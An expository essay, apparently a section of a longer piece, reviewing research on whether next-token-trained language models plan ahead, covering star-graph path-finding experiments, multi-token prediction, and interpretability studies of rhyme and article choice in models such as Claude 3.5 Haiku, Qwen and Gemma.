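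But if the reversals are part of the training, the agent can learn a larger rule that covers them too. Either room can be the good one, and the options can lead to the rooms in either of two ways, so there are only four situations, each with its own correct choice. An agent that has met all four many times could recognise the situation and recall the answer. The reversal is much more informative the first time, provided the agent has seen the new transitions but hasn't yet had to choose under them. Even then, passing the test rules out only the alternative explanations that someone thought to test. With networks, researchers can also check the computation itself.

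## Does training on the next step teach a model to look ahead?

If a network's records include walkers changing course, it could learn to predict how people adapt, but training would have to extract that from errors on single steps. There is a good theoretical reason to think it can. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its elements, each given the ones before it:

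P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

In next-token training, a model's loss on each token is −log P, where P is the probability it gave that token. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, the losses on the tokens add up to the loss on the whole sequence. A model that gave every next token its true probability would therefore give every complete sentence, route or game its true probability.

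Such a model has to take the future into account whenever the present token depends on it. In the maze with crossing arms, suppose the correct first move is left and 90% of walkers make it. A predictor that works out where the arms lead gives "left" a probability of 0.9, for an average loss of 0.33 on that move. A predictor that can't tell the arms apart gives "left" a probability of 0.5, for an average loss of 0.69. Training therefore favours the first predictor, even though it only scores predictions of the next move.

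Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, accept this argument but note that it shows only that an ideal next-token predictor exists for any kind of sequence. They think the main problem is that training may not find this predictor, whereas critics usually object that small errors accumulate when a model generates text from its own output. With a 1% chance of error per token, for example, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is over 86%. But if the model's predictions are good at each step, another program could check its output, back up and try again. This would not help if training never produced good next-token predictions.

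### How later errors shape earlier computations

Next-token training can teach a model to compute information that helps it predict later tokens, at least in a transformer. The network uses the same weights at every position and can draw on what it computed at earlier positions. When training corrects an error on the tenth token, it therefore also adjusts how the network processes the third. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two ways information useful for later tokens could end up in the network's earlier activations.

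"Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?" describes two ways a network could compute something useful for later tokens. In pre-caching, the network computes something at the third position because it will help predict the tenth token, even though it doesn't help predict the fourth. With breadcrumbs, the network computes only what helps predict the fourth token, and this happens to help with the tenth as well. For example, working out that a text is a recipe helps predict the next word and also helps twenty words later.

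To separate the two, they trained some networks "myopically", blocking the corrections that errors on later tokens would normally make to earlier computations. A myopic network can still use what it computed earlier, but each of those computations was trained only to predict its own next token. If a myopic network does much worse than a normally trained one, pre-caching matters.

The first experiment used a task that makes pre-caching useful. The network receives a random number x at each position and usually has to repeat it. With probability p, it must instead output the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous numbers. A two-layer network does badly if it has to compute ten sines at once, but it can do well by computing each sine when the number arrives and storing it. With p at 0.01, a given sine has a 90% chance of never being needed. The normally trained network still learned to store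 them. Its loss was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic network and 1.26 for always answering zero.

On ordinary text, the difference was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained networks of GPT-2's smallest size (124 million parameters) from scratch and got a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that couldn't use earlier positions had a loss of 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept most of the benefit of context without any pre-caching, which supports the breadcrumbs explanation. The gap grew with size in a set of models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. However, the researchers started that experiment with normally trained models, so part of the gap may come from disrupting what the larger models had learned.

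Pre-caching also differs from look-ahead. A stored sine describes the current number and is kept in case it becomes useful, but it doesn't represent any later step.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, describe another route, through shared weights. The network applies the same weights at every position, so something it learns to compute at position 40, where it helps immediately, will also tend to appear at position 5, where it doesn't. They measured each route's contribution in a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. At any point in a game, some squares have no effect on which moves are legal next. The network still represented those squares, though less accurately than the ones that mattered immediately. Pre-caching and shared weights both contributed to these representations,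 but the pressure to predict the next move had no measurable effect on them.

Rofin and colleagues' results on text are mixed. Very small networks trained on children's stories had a loss of 2.53 with normal training and 3.29 with myopic training. This gap is much larger than GPT-2's, so its size depends on more than the size of the model. In Gemma 2, a language model from Google, they measured how strongly each feature affects later predictions relative to the next one, and how useful it is for reading out tokens up to five places further on. The two measures were negatively correlated, so the features that best revealed coming tokens tended to be ones the model was using for the next token anyway. Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. But the result is an average over many features in ordinary text, so a model could still occasionally prepare for a particular word.

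### The star graph

Bachmann and Nagarajan looked for the simplest task on which next-token training would fail, and chose a larger version of the fork, called a star graph. Several arms of equal length lead out from a centre, and the goal is the last node of one arm. The model receives a list of all the connections in random order, followed by the start and the goal, and has to write the path between them. The node labels are random numbers that change from graph to graph, so the model can't memorise routes.

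The model can solve the task easily by working backwards. It can find the connection that ends at the goal, then the one that leads into that connection, and so on back to the centre. Then it can write the path forwards.

The trouble comes from teacher forcing, the standard practice of training a sequence model on the true preceding elements instead of its own outputs. Suppose there are five arms and the model has to write four nodes. When it predicts the second node, its input already contains the correct first node, so it only has to find the connection in the list that starts there and copy the other end. The same method works for the third and fourth nodes, but not for the first, because five connections start at the centre and a model that can only copy has to guess among them.

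Given the true preceding nodes, this model predicts the first node correctly one time in five and the other three every time, so it gets (3 + 0.2) / 4, or 80%, of tokens right. When it generates a path on its own, it picks an arm at random and follows it to the end without error, so it reaches the goal 20% of the time.

Bachmann and Nagarajan found this pattern. They trained a small transformer, a larger pre-trained one (GPT-2 large) and Mamba, which has a different architecture, on 200,000 star graphs each, until the networks fitted the training examples perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, the networks found the right path about as often as random guessing would. According to *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), two arms were enough to cause the failure. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a randomly chosen first node, the networks followed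 the arm starting at that node to its end almost 100% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal.

### Why copying removes the signal for the first choice

Copying does harm even though training still penalizes every wrong first node. Tracing back from the goal would remove that penalty, so we might expect training to find that method eventually.

Tracing back is hard to learn because it takes several correct operations in a row. In the example, the model has to step back from the fourth node to the third, then to the second and then to the first. If any of these operations is wrong, the model ends up somewhere arbitrary and its guess is no better than before. If there were ten candidate operations for each step, only one of the 1,000 combinations would reduce the loss, and the other 999 would provide no information about how to improve. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove, under certain assumptions,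 that learning from the first node alone takes time that grows exponentially with the number of steps.

The later nodes could have supplied those hints. The third node is one step back from the goal, so a model that had to predict it without seeing the second would be rewarded for learning a single backward step. It could then use that step to learn the next one back. But copying is easier, and the model learns it early. Once copying predicts the later nodes perfectly, their losses fall to almost zero and they stop contributing to training. Only the first node still produces a large error, and that error carries no information about the steps in between.

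Two other experiments support this account. In one, the networks had to write the path backwards, from the goal to the start. Each node then followed from the previous one, and even small networks learned the task. In the other, Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the true preceding nodes with a meaningless symbol, which made copying impossible. Most networks then couldn't even fit the training data, but those trained on some of the easier graphs learned to find paths in new graphs too. These networks learned the last nodes first and worked back towards the start.

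Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that something similar affects stories. A writer may need to decide on a backstory before introducing the conflict that the backstory later resolves. A model that always sees the true conflict and backstory can learn to write plausible resolutions without learning that the writer chose the conflict to make the resolution possible. Bachmann and Nagarajan haven't tested this, and ordinary text has far more clues about what is coming than a shuffled list of connections.

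### More data, and its price

Later work shows that ordinary next-token transformers can learn to find paths in star graphs. In *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026) trained such networks on a new graph each time, up to a limit of 50 million, instead of reusing a fixed set. The networks also had to predict each graph's list of connections as well as the path, just as a language model in normal pre-training predicts all of its text. Predicting the list greatly reduced the number of examples needed, possibly because it gives the network another training signal for representing which nodes connect.

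A next-token predictor can overcome the copying shortcut, but the number of examples it needs rises steeply as the graphs grow. Trainin and colleagues compared these networks with diffusion models, which start from a blank sequence and can fill in its positions in any order. The diffusion models needed far fewer examples on large graphs, and they filled in the path from the goal backwards. This advantage disappeared when both kinds of network had to produce only the first node, and also when both had to write the path in reverse. The next-token networks had needed more examples because they had to produce the hardest node before any of the easy ones.

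### How many steps can a model trace silently?

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) removed the copying shortcut by asking only for the first node. The model must do all the tracing internally, in the single pass that produces that node. They call the number of steps it can trace its latent planning depth, which is the length of the arms. They trained each model on graphs of a single depth, so it couldn't learn on short arms and work up to longer ones. A model passed at a given depth if it did significantly better than guessing for at least one number of arms.

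| Model | How it learned the task | Greatest depth passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small transformer (1.6 million parameters) | Trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B and Qwen 3 8B | Fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B and GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Examples in the prompt, no training | 7 |

The small transformer's success at depth three shows that next-token training can produce some look-ahead from errors on the first move alone. Its failure at depth four fits the earlier result on the five-armed graph with four nodes to write, which also has depth four. Adding layers or widening them didn't help.

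Where the small transformer succeeded, it seems to have learned to trace back from the goal. With three or more arms, its attention concentrated on the connections between the goal and the start, and moved from the goal towards the centre through successive layers. In the networks that failed, attention was spread almost evenly over the graph. This evidence for the mechanism is only suggestive, because it comes from observing attention rather than intervening on it.

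The larger models show more clearly that finding the method is harder than using it. None of the fine-tuned models learned anything when Xu and colleagues trained them directly on arms of six, seven or eight steps, but the best of those trained on five steps could handle arms of up to eight. When a model failed on longer arms, it often chose a node on the correct arm that was too far from the centre, as if it had worked backwards from the goal and stopped too soon. 95% of Qwen 2.5 7B's errors were of this kind.

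When the researchers instead trained models to write out each backward step before answering, the models solved graphs with 20 steps after only 20 training updates. Writing out the steps gives the model a target for each one, which the single-node task lacks.

I would not read much into the exact numbers in the table.

 

The fine-tuned models' success was uneven and didn't track difficulty. At depth five, Qwen 3 32B was almost perfect with four or five arms but no better than chance with two, three or ten. This suggests that some training runs happened to find the method and others didn't. GPT-4o had only 100 training examples for each type of graph, and the small transformer went through the same 100,000 graphs repeatedly and memorised them when it failed. Xu and colleagues doubt that more data would remove the limit, because performance drops so abruptly from near-perfect to chance, but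 they can't rule it out. GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026 and stronger models have come out since, so its limit of seven steps is not a measure of current models.

### Learning short routes first

Mixing easy and hard problems makes a large difference. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to name the next node on the way to a goal in more varied graphs, with up to 41 nodes. They varied how many steps ahead the model had to search, made each number of steps equally common in training, and built the graphs so that simple rules of thumb wouldn't work.

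Their six-layer network became almost perfect at every search depth it had trained on, up to 20 steps. A network trained on searches of up to 12 steps could also handle 13 and 14 steps, but no more. When the researchers instead trained the network on randomly generated graphs, it failed on longer searches because it rarely saw any. The goal in those graphs is usually only a step or two away.

They also worked out how the trained networks did it. For each node in the graph, the network stores a set of other nodes that can be reached from it. At each layer, it merges sets that overlap. If node 1 leads to node 3, and node 3 leads to node 5, the next layer records that node 1 leads to node 5. The reach of these sets can double at every layer, so six layers can cover many more than six steps. The network learns to merge sets on short problems, and longer problems only require more merges.

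Merging sets is closer to planning than tracing back from the goal. A network that traces back follows a single path without evaluating the other arms, while one that merges sets computes where every option leads and can pick the neighbour from which the goal is reachable. But it stores sets of places rather than sequences of moves, so it's debatable whether it forms plans in the sense of Bush and colleagues.

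With the size of the network fixed, fewer training runs succeeded as the graphs gained more nodes, and larger networks didn't learn more reliably. Letting the network write out its search step by step didn't solve this either, whereas Xu and colleagues succeeded easily on star graphs. But the tasks differ, because a star graph has only one way back from the goal, while a general search has to keep track of which branches it has already tried.

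### Predicting several tokens at once

Another remedy is to change the training target. In multi-token prediction, the network has several outputs, which at each position predict the next token, the one after that, and so on. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the extra outputs only in training. Their models still wrote answers one token at a time.

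On star graphs with two arms, networks trained to predict the next token stayed at 50% accuracy with every amount of training data tested. Networks trained to predict one additional token reached 100% with half a million examples.

The extra outputs probably help by preventing copying, since the network has to predict the second node before it is given the first. To test whether they also help in other ways, Huang and colleagues used a binary tree, in which the path splits at every node along the way. Copying a connection doesn't work there because there are always two to choose from. Next-token networks began to learn this task and improved with more data, which is further evidence that copying was a large part of the original problem. Networks that predicted several tokens still did better in most settings, especially when data or network size was limited.

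They found the same on two harder tasks. In Countdown, where the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose only slightly, from 60% with next-token training to 65% with seven tokens. In 3-SAT, a logic puzzle where it has to find values for variables that satisfy every clause, accuracy rose from 10% to 87%.

For the simplest star graph, with two arms of two steps each, Huang and colleagues explain the remaining advantage mathematically. To solve it, the network's first layer must pick up the goal from the prompt, and its second layer must find the connection that ends there. With next-token training, the first layer gets corrections only through the second, which gives equal weight to everything at the start of training. These corrections therefore push the first layer to attend to the whole list of connections and away from the goal. An extra output that has to predict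 the goal gives the first layer a correct target of its own. Once the first layer has learned to pick up the goal, the second layer's task is easy.

The proof covers a heavily simplified two-layer network in which the extra output reads directly from the first layer, and it assumes the layers learn one after the other. Huang and colleagues report similar attention patterns in a standard eight-layer transformer on larger star graphs, so the explanation may apply there too.

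### Predicting the next internal state

Multi-token prediction trains a model to predict a fixed number of tokens ahead. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* proposes a target that is only one step away but has no fixed horizon. While the transformer learns to predict the next token, a small additional network learns to predict the transformer's next internal state from the transformer's current state and the next token. Training also adjusts the transformer to make its states easier to predict.

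The aim is for each state to become what the paper calls a belief state, a summary of the past that contains everything relevant to predicting the future. Next-token training alone doesn't guarantee this, because a transformer can always look back at earlier tokens and so doesn't need to keep a complete summary at each position.

The paper proves that a transformer that met both targets perfectly would have belief states. The current state determines the probabilities of the next token. The state and that token together determine the next state, which determines the probabilities of the token after that, and so on to the end. The current state must therefore contain all the information from the past that is needed for any of those later predictions.

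The target summarizes what comes later, so information about distant events can travel back one step at a time, as in temporal-difference learning. The paper reports better results than next-token training on tasks that require looking ahead. A belief state preserves the information needed to predict what will probably happen, but it isn't a plan. Someone could have a complete summary of a chess game so far without having considered any possible next move.

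### When the graph is in the weights

In all the star-graph experiments so far, the model met a new graph in each prompt. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, instead had a network memorise one very large star graph. In some training examples, the network received a node and had to output its neighbour. In others, it received the last node of an arm and had to output the whole path from the centre. The researchers then tested the network on arms whose complete paths it had never seen.

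The model succeeded with ordinary next-token training, even on massive graphs. This is surprising because the copying shortcut was still available for the later nodes, and finding the first node still seemed to require a long chain of lookups with no help along the way.

The network apparently found the first node without working through the many steps of the chain. Training gave nodes on the same arm similar internal representations, which are lists of numbers, even if those nodes had never appeared together. One would expect these representations to be arbitrary labels that the network uses to look up neighbours. Because they are similar along each arm, the network can find the first node with a single comparison, by picking the neighbour of the centre whose representation is closest to the goal's.

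The researchers can't fully explain why this happens. A plain table of neighbours would fit the training examples just as well and is sometimes easier to find. They trace part of the answer to simpler networks' natural tendency to learn a graph's broad structure first. The result also depended on the training examples, since on large graphs the network had to learn each connection in both directions.

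This stored arrangement resembles a successor table, since both record which places lie near each other over many steps and neither requires a rollout. They may also share a weakness. If someone cut a connection in the middle of an arm, the nodes beyond it would still have representations similar to the rest of the arm until further training changed them. Noroozizadeh and colleagues didn't test this, but they suggest that such interdependence could make it harder to edit a single fact. The network has learned to find paths in one graph, but that doesn't give it a method for finding paths in a new one.

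### Longer horizons build better maps

How far ahead a network is trained to predict can also affect whether it forms a map of its surroundings. Ratzon and Barak (2025), in *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning*, describe earlier work that compared recurrent networks trained to predict far ahead with ones trained to predict only the next step. Only the networks trained to predict far ahead developed a continuous attractor, a family of stable activity patterns that vary smoothly from one to the next, as positions in a space do.

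Ratzon and Barak looked for the reason in a much simpler setting. An agent stands at one of S places along a line and jumps up to A places in either direction, so the horizon here is A, the longest jump. The network receives the agent's starting place and the jump, and predicts where the agent lands. The codes for the places are unrelated, so nothing in the input shows that place 4 is next to place 5.

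With short jumps, the networks predicted perfectly but represented the places in no useful order. With jumps of up to half the length of the line, they represented the places in their real order.

Both kinds of network had solved their task, so accuracy doesn't explain the difference. With ten places and jumps of at most one, there are 28 combinations of place and jump, and a network can learn each as a separate fact. With jumps of up to five there are 80, but a network can handle them all with one rule, which is to number the places in order and add the jump. A longer horizon adds more facts to learn without making the rule more complicated, and deep networks tend to settle on simpler solutions.

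Ratzon and Barak found the same pattern in more realistic simulations. In one, an agent moved through four rooms whose appearance changed smoothly within each room and abruptly between rooms. The network's representation mostly reflected which views looked alike when the horizon was short, but joined the rooms into a single continuous map when it was longer.

The horizon needed for an ordered map grew in proportion to the size of the environment. If jumps of up to ten places are enough for a short corridor, a corridor ten times as long needs jumps of up to about a hundred. A network trained only on the next step has the same horizon however large its environment is, so any map it forms must come from something else, such as training that adjusts earlier computations to reduce later errors.

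## Do language models choose words with later words in view?

Ordinary text requires less foresight than a graph puzzle, because most words can be chosen well enough from the ones just before them. But sometimes an earlier word depends on a later one. A writer needs "an" rather than "a" if the next word is "accountant", and a poet has to choose words that let the line end on a rhyme. Researchers have used such cases to test whether language models prepare for words they haven't written yet.

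The earliest studies only read information out of the network. In *Future Lens* (2023), Pal and colleagues decoded several upcoming tokens from a model's internal state at a single token, but they didn't call this planning. Hanna and Ameisen recount that other groups later decoded the topic of the next paragraph, or features of a whole response, and treated their success as evidence of planning. But decoding this information couldn't show that the model used it, for the same reason that a probe can predict 12 from the internal state of a model that is only counting in twos.

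### A rhyme before the line begins

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues published the first experiment that changed a language model's representation of a later word and observed the effect on the words before it. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. In an example from Anthropic's plain-language account, Haiku completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

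The second line has to make sense after the first and also rhyme with "grab it". A model could write whatever seems natural and look for a rhyme only when it reaches the last word. To find out whether Haiku did this, the researchers trained a transcoder, an auxiliary network that redescribes a model's internal activity as a large set of features. Only a few features are active at any moment, and ideally each stands for one concept. Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku began the second line.

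When the researchers suppressed those features, Haiku ended the line with other rhymes, such as "habit", much more often, and the earlier words changed too. In one new line, "His hunger was a powerful habit", the wording leads up to a habit rather than to an animal, as the comparison in the original line did. The researchers also injected a feature for "green", which neither rhymes nor fits the context, and Haiku ended the line with that word.

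So the early representation affected both the ending and the route to it, as Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning requires. Maar and colleagues point out that the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one closed model, which outsiders can't check. The "green" result also gives some reason to doubt that Haiku was planning in the fuller sense adopted earlier, because a system that checked where its chosen word would lead had a good reason to drop one that broke the rhyme. It's possible, though, that Haiku does make such checks and the researchers' push was strong enough to override them.

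### "An accountant"

To test open models of different sizes, Hanna and Ameisen collected 458 descriptions of professions and objects, such as "Someone who handles financial records is". They checked whether five Qwen-3 models, ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, continued each description with "a" or "an".

When "a" was correct, every model wrote it more than 80% of the time. This is weak evidence that they looked ahead, because "a" is much more common than "an". When "an" was correct, the two smallest models always wrote "a". The middle two did better as size increased, and the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" more than 80% of the time.

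Small models sometimes chose the wrong word even when they could work out which word should come later. In a companion task, a model reads that there were 5 dogs but 4 left, and has to continue after "Now there". Small models could calculate that one dog remained and still write "there are 1 dog".

Next, Hanna and Ameisen searched for features that might carry the plan. They looked for features at the last word of the prompt that either pushed the model towards the later word or responded mainly to texts containing it. Even models that usually got the article wrong had such features. To test whether these features mattered, the researchers set them to zero when the model had succeeded and multiplied them by five when it had failed. Zeroing made the correct article less likely and boosting made it much more likely, but almost only when the correct article was "an". This makes sense if "a"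 is the default and the model needs the later word only to depart from it. Boosting also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, so these models had the connection from "accountant" to "an" but often didn't activate it strongly enough. Boosting randomly chosen features didn't improve performance.

"An" and "accountant" often occur together, so a simpler explanation for these results might be that a feature for "accountant" directly raises the probability of "an". The researchers tested this by repeating the interventions while holding the model's other features fixed, which blocks any indirect route. The effects became much weaker, and boosting now hurt about as often as it helped. Much of the influence must therefore pass through intermediate features, and the researchers found some that specifically promote "a" or "an".

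A sceptic could also say that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word that takes two tokens. Hanna and Ameisen reply that this is much less plausible for "is 1 dog left", where the same pattern appears. I find their reply convincing, but the horizon in both tasks is only two tokens.

The ability also doesn't carry over reliably from one task to another. In Spanish, where the model must choose between "el" and "la" before a noun, no model wrote "la" more than 60% of the time when it was correct, and few planning features were active. Results were better in Chinese, where nouns need particular measure words before them, a little like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". When the researchers swapped the planning features between ten sentences, the measure word changed to the expected one in 20% to 52% of cases, generally more often in larger models. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn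 planning piecemeal, starting where it's common and where mistakes increase the training loss most.

### Why couplets gave a different answer

The same researchers then tested couplets, using 985 first lines on 43 topics. The 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, or 80% if only the vowel had to match.

The mechanism they found looks more like improvisation than like Haiku's early choice of "rabbit". The rhyme has little influence on most of the second line. Near the end, features that signal the approaching line ending activate and direct the model's attention back to the end of the first line, where it retrieves the sound to rhyme with. When the researchers boosted these features early in the line, the rhyme came more than two words early. When they suppressed them, every model except the smallest rhymed less than 20% of the time, even on couplets it had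 previously rhymed correctly.

They also changed the target sound, by suppressing the rhyme features at the end of the first line and boosting those from a different couplet. The 14-billion-parameter model switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, and the words in the middle of the line changed as well. This resembles the Haiku result, but the researchers also tested whether the new middle words helped the model reach the new rhyme. They removed the last word from both the old and the new version of the line and had the model complete each, while still pushing it towards the new sound. It was about equally likely to produce the new rhyme in either case, so the new middle words had not helped.

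The larger models showed some exceptions. When a model wrote "in the night", a feature for "night" sometimes became active shortly before the word. When Hanna and Ameisen boosted such features in fragments of children's stories, the models sometimes wrote a fitting phrase, such as "a recurring dream". But even in the largest model, only 10% of the outputs were coherent, contained the feature's word and adapted the preceding words to it.

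Maar and colleagues concluded instead that this kind of planning is universal, down to models of 1 billion parameters. The disagreement comes partly from their looser criterion, described earlier, and partly from where they intervened. They averaged a model's activations over first lines with a target rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference at a single token. Adding it at the last word of the first line steered the rhyme in all 23 models. In one example, a line about a house of "reddish brick" had led to "enduring every trick", but steering towards "-ain" made "sun and rain" the favoured ending.

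But the model has to rhyme with the last word of the first line, so changing the activations at that word may simply change the model's record of it. A model that improvises, looking back for the sound only near the end of the rhyming line, would then switch rhymes too. The intervention shows where the rhyme comes from but not when the model chooses it.

In their other test, which avoids this problem, models filled in the rhyme word from the second line alone. All the models supplied the original rhyme more often than chance, but as noted earlier, a line's last word can be predictable from the rest of the line for many reasons.

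The two groups' findings about articles are also compatible, though they seem to conflict. Maar and colleagues asked questions with answers such as "an eye" or "a heart", and pushing a model towards one noun at the question mark changed how often it wrote "a" or "an". This happened in every model, including ones far smaller than the 14-billion-parameter model that Hanna and Ameisen needed for reliable success. An outside push can reveal a connection too weak to produce the right article unaided, as boosting did in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen models.

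### Where the rhyme is kept

If a model has already chosen its rhyme by the time the second line begins, changing its state at the line break should change the rhyme. Ma and Rui found this effect only in Gemma 3 27B. The table shows how often models switched to another couplet's rhyme when the researchers patched in that couplet's activations at one position, in every layer at once.

| Model | Replacing the rhyme word | Replacing the line break |
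| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

In Gemma 3 27B, the rhyme depends on the rhyme word in the early layers and on the line break from about layer 30. Most of the transfer between the two goes through five attention heads, the components that copy information between positions. These heads alone shifted the rhyme in 57% of lines, compared with 63% when the line break's whole state was replaced at the best single layer. These figures are rough because they come from only five pairs of prompts, but the contrast with the other models is very large.

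Maar and colleagues found a similar effect at the line break in Gemma 2 9B, a smaller and older model that Ma and Rui didn't test. Llama 3.1 70B is much larger and shows no such effect, so size can't be the whole explanation. Nobody has yet explained what the two Gemma models have in common that could produce it.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) reports a negative result from one open model writing the fourth line of a poem. The researchers used pairs of prompts that differed as little as possible except in their rhyme, and replaced the model's entire state at the line break before the fourth line. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 of 1,260 without the replacement, a difference that could easily be chance. The state at the line break did contain information about how the previous line had ended, but the model didn't use it to choose a rhyme six words later.

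Only a few models, then, seem to choose a rhyme early as Haiku does. Most of the open models tested so far produce their rhymes by looking back at earlier words. Even for Gemma 3 27B, Ma and Rui measured only the final rhyme. They showed that a state at the line break controls that rhyme, but they didn't test whether it also shapes the words in between.

### How far ahead can researchers read a model's reasoning?

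Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which raises the question of whether they also look ahead over longer stretches of text. A model might compute its answer before writing the steps, so that the steps don't affect the answer, or it might reach the answer by writing them.

In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on two models' internal states as the models wrote out their reasoning on 12 tasks. (This is not the group that studied star graphs in *The Depth Ceiling*.) The clearest case is Parity, a task in which the model must say whether a given digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The prompt contains the whole sequence, so a model could in principle compute the answer before it writes anything.

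It apparently doesn't. In a 7-billion-parameter model the researchers had trained on these tasks, a probe's accuracy was 49%, 51% and 51% after the model had counted the fourth-, third- and second-last digits, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy rose to 97% once the model had counted the last digit. The pattern was almost the same in Qwen3-32B.

A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is missing, but the models also did little better than chance when they had to answer without writing out any steps. Parity is a poor test of partial foresight, though, because a single uncounted digit can reverse the answer. A model that had silently counted most of the digits ahead would look the same as one that hadn't started.

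On questions of common sense and general knowledge, the probes could often predict the answer from the first few tokens, but less accurately than the model answered when it skipped the written reasoning. Xu and colleagues call this early prediction a gist, and think it comes from matching the question to familiar patterns. The probes had trouble predicting the words of the reasoning far ahead. In the specially trained model, the probe's top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time for the next two tokens, and accuracy generally fell after that. It stayed higher on tasks like Parity, where the written steps follow a regular pattern that a probe can learn.

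The probes could sometimes predict how long the reasoning would be, as in Parity, where the length depends mostly on how many digits the prompt contains. Their predictions were poor in another task, where the length depends on the route between two points in a graph. The successful predictions therefore may not mean that the model had a plan for the whole solution.

### Events in stories

Writing stories seems to require more foresight than arithmetic does, though it involves foreseeing events more than particular words. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters write 500 stories each. Another language model marked 23,355 events and labelled each as a change within a character, between characters or in the world around them. The researchers then used probes at the end of each event to predict the types of later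 events.

In every model, they did better than a baseline that used only how common each type was, and this held for at least four events ahead. In Gemma it held for nine, although few stories were long enough to test that far.

Jung and colleagues then tested how much of this foresight could come from the text alone. A reader who knows that two characters have quarrelled can guess that their relationship will change. The researchers gave the text written so far to a separate model, which turned it into a list of numbers, and trained the same kind of probe on those numbers. The story-writing model's activations beat both main versions of this text-only predictor only for the next event, by 0.04 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. For later events, the text did about as well, so those results give no evidence that the model has settled anything about the plot that a reader couldn't infer.

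Jung and colleagues also used one probe to steer the stories towards or away from changes in characters' relationships. In OLMo, a model whose training data is public, a fairly strong push raised the average share of such events by 17 percentage points, and the opposite push lowered it by 24. In Gemma, where the probe had also predicted these events well, strong pushes in either direction reduced them and made much of the text incoherent. Even the OLMo result is weaker evidence of look-ahead than the rhyme interventions, because the push was applied at every token. That can fill a story with quarrels and friendships even if the model never uses the information to prepare for its next event.

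### Does a model represent the paths it doesn't take?

All the studies so far concern text that the model went on to write. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, also looked for signs of continuations that the model could have written but didn't. They trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through graphs. Each graph contained two correct paths and a decoy path, and the three shared no intermediate nodes.

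The researchers compressed the network's activity from before it began its answer into a short code, and did the same for each path. They then calculated the mutual information between the activity's code and each path's code, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Using only cases the network answered correctly, they took the ratio of the mutual information for the correct path it hadn't chosen to that for the decoy. A ratio of 1 would mean that the activity carried no more information about the unchosen path than about the decoy.

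| Training target | Ratio, four-node paths | Accuracy, four-node paths | Ratio, six-node paths | Accuracy, six-node paths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Next token | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Several tokens | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

The networks carry information about the other correct path, much more clearly on short paths than on long ones. But they may not be comparing the two paths to choose between them. A network that works out which nodes connect to the goal will mark both correct paths in the process, and could then pick one arbitrarily. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measured only a statistical association and didn't change the representation of the unchosen path to see whether the choice changed. The evidence from Haiku is somewhat better. It represented more than one candidate rhyme in advance, and when the researchers suppressed "rabbit", an alternative replaced it. Nobody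 has shown, however, that Haiku selects one candidate because of the line it would lead to.

The same study helps to explain why estimates of a model's horizon vary so much. When the networks learned an artificial grammar, in which each token depends mainly on its neighbours, their initial activity contained the most information about the first token they would write. Ten tokens later, this had fallen to about a fifth. On the shorter paths, the initial activity contained more information about the second intermediate node than about the first, as it might if the network worked backwards from the goal. The architecture was the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the tasks the networks had learned.

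### Do models change course?

A planner must be able to drop a plan that turns out badly, and Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) argue in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* that language models do change course early in a response. In their account, a prompt written by a person differs slightly from the text a model would produce, so the model starts out uncertain and relies on general expectations. As the model adds its own words, the context becomes more familiar and the plan becomes more stable.

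Researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B for lists of 60 guesses at the heights of random British adults, and tried to predict each guess from the model's state eight tokens earlier, about three guesses back. The predictions became much better as the lists grew. Late in the lists, they explained nearly 80% of the variation in Llama's guesses and almost all of the variation in Qwen's.

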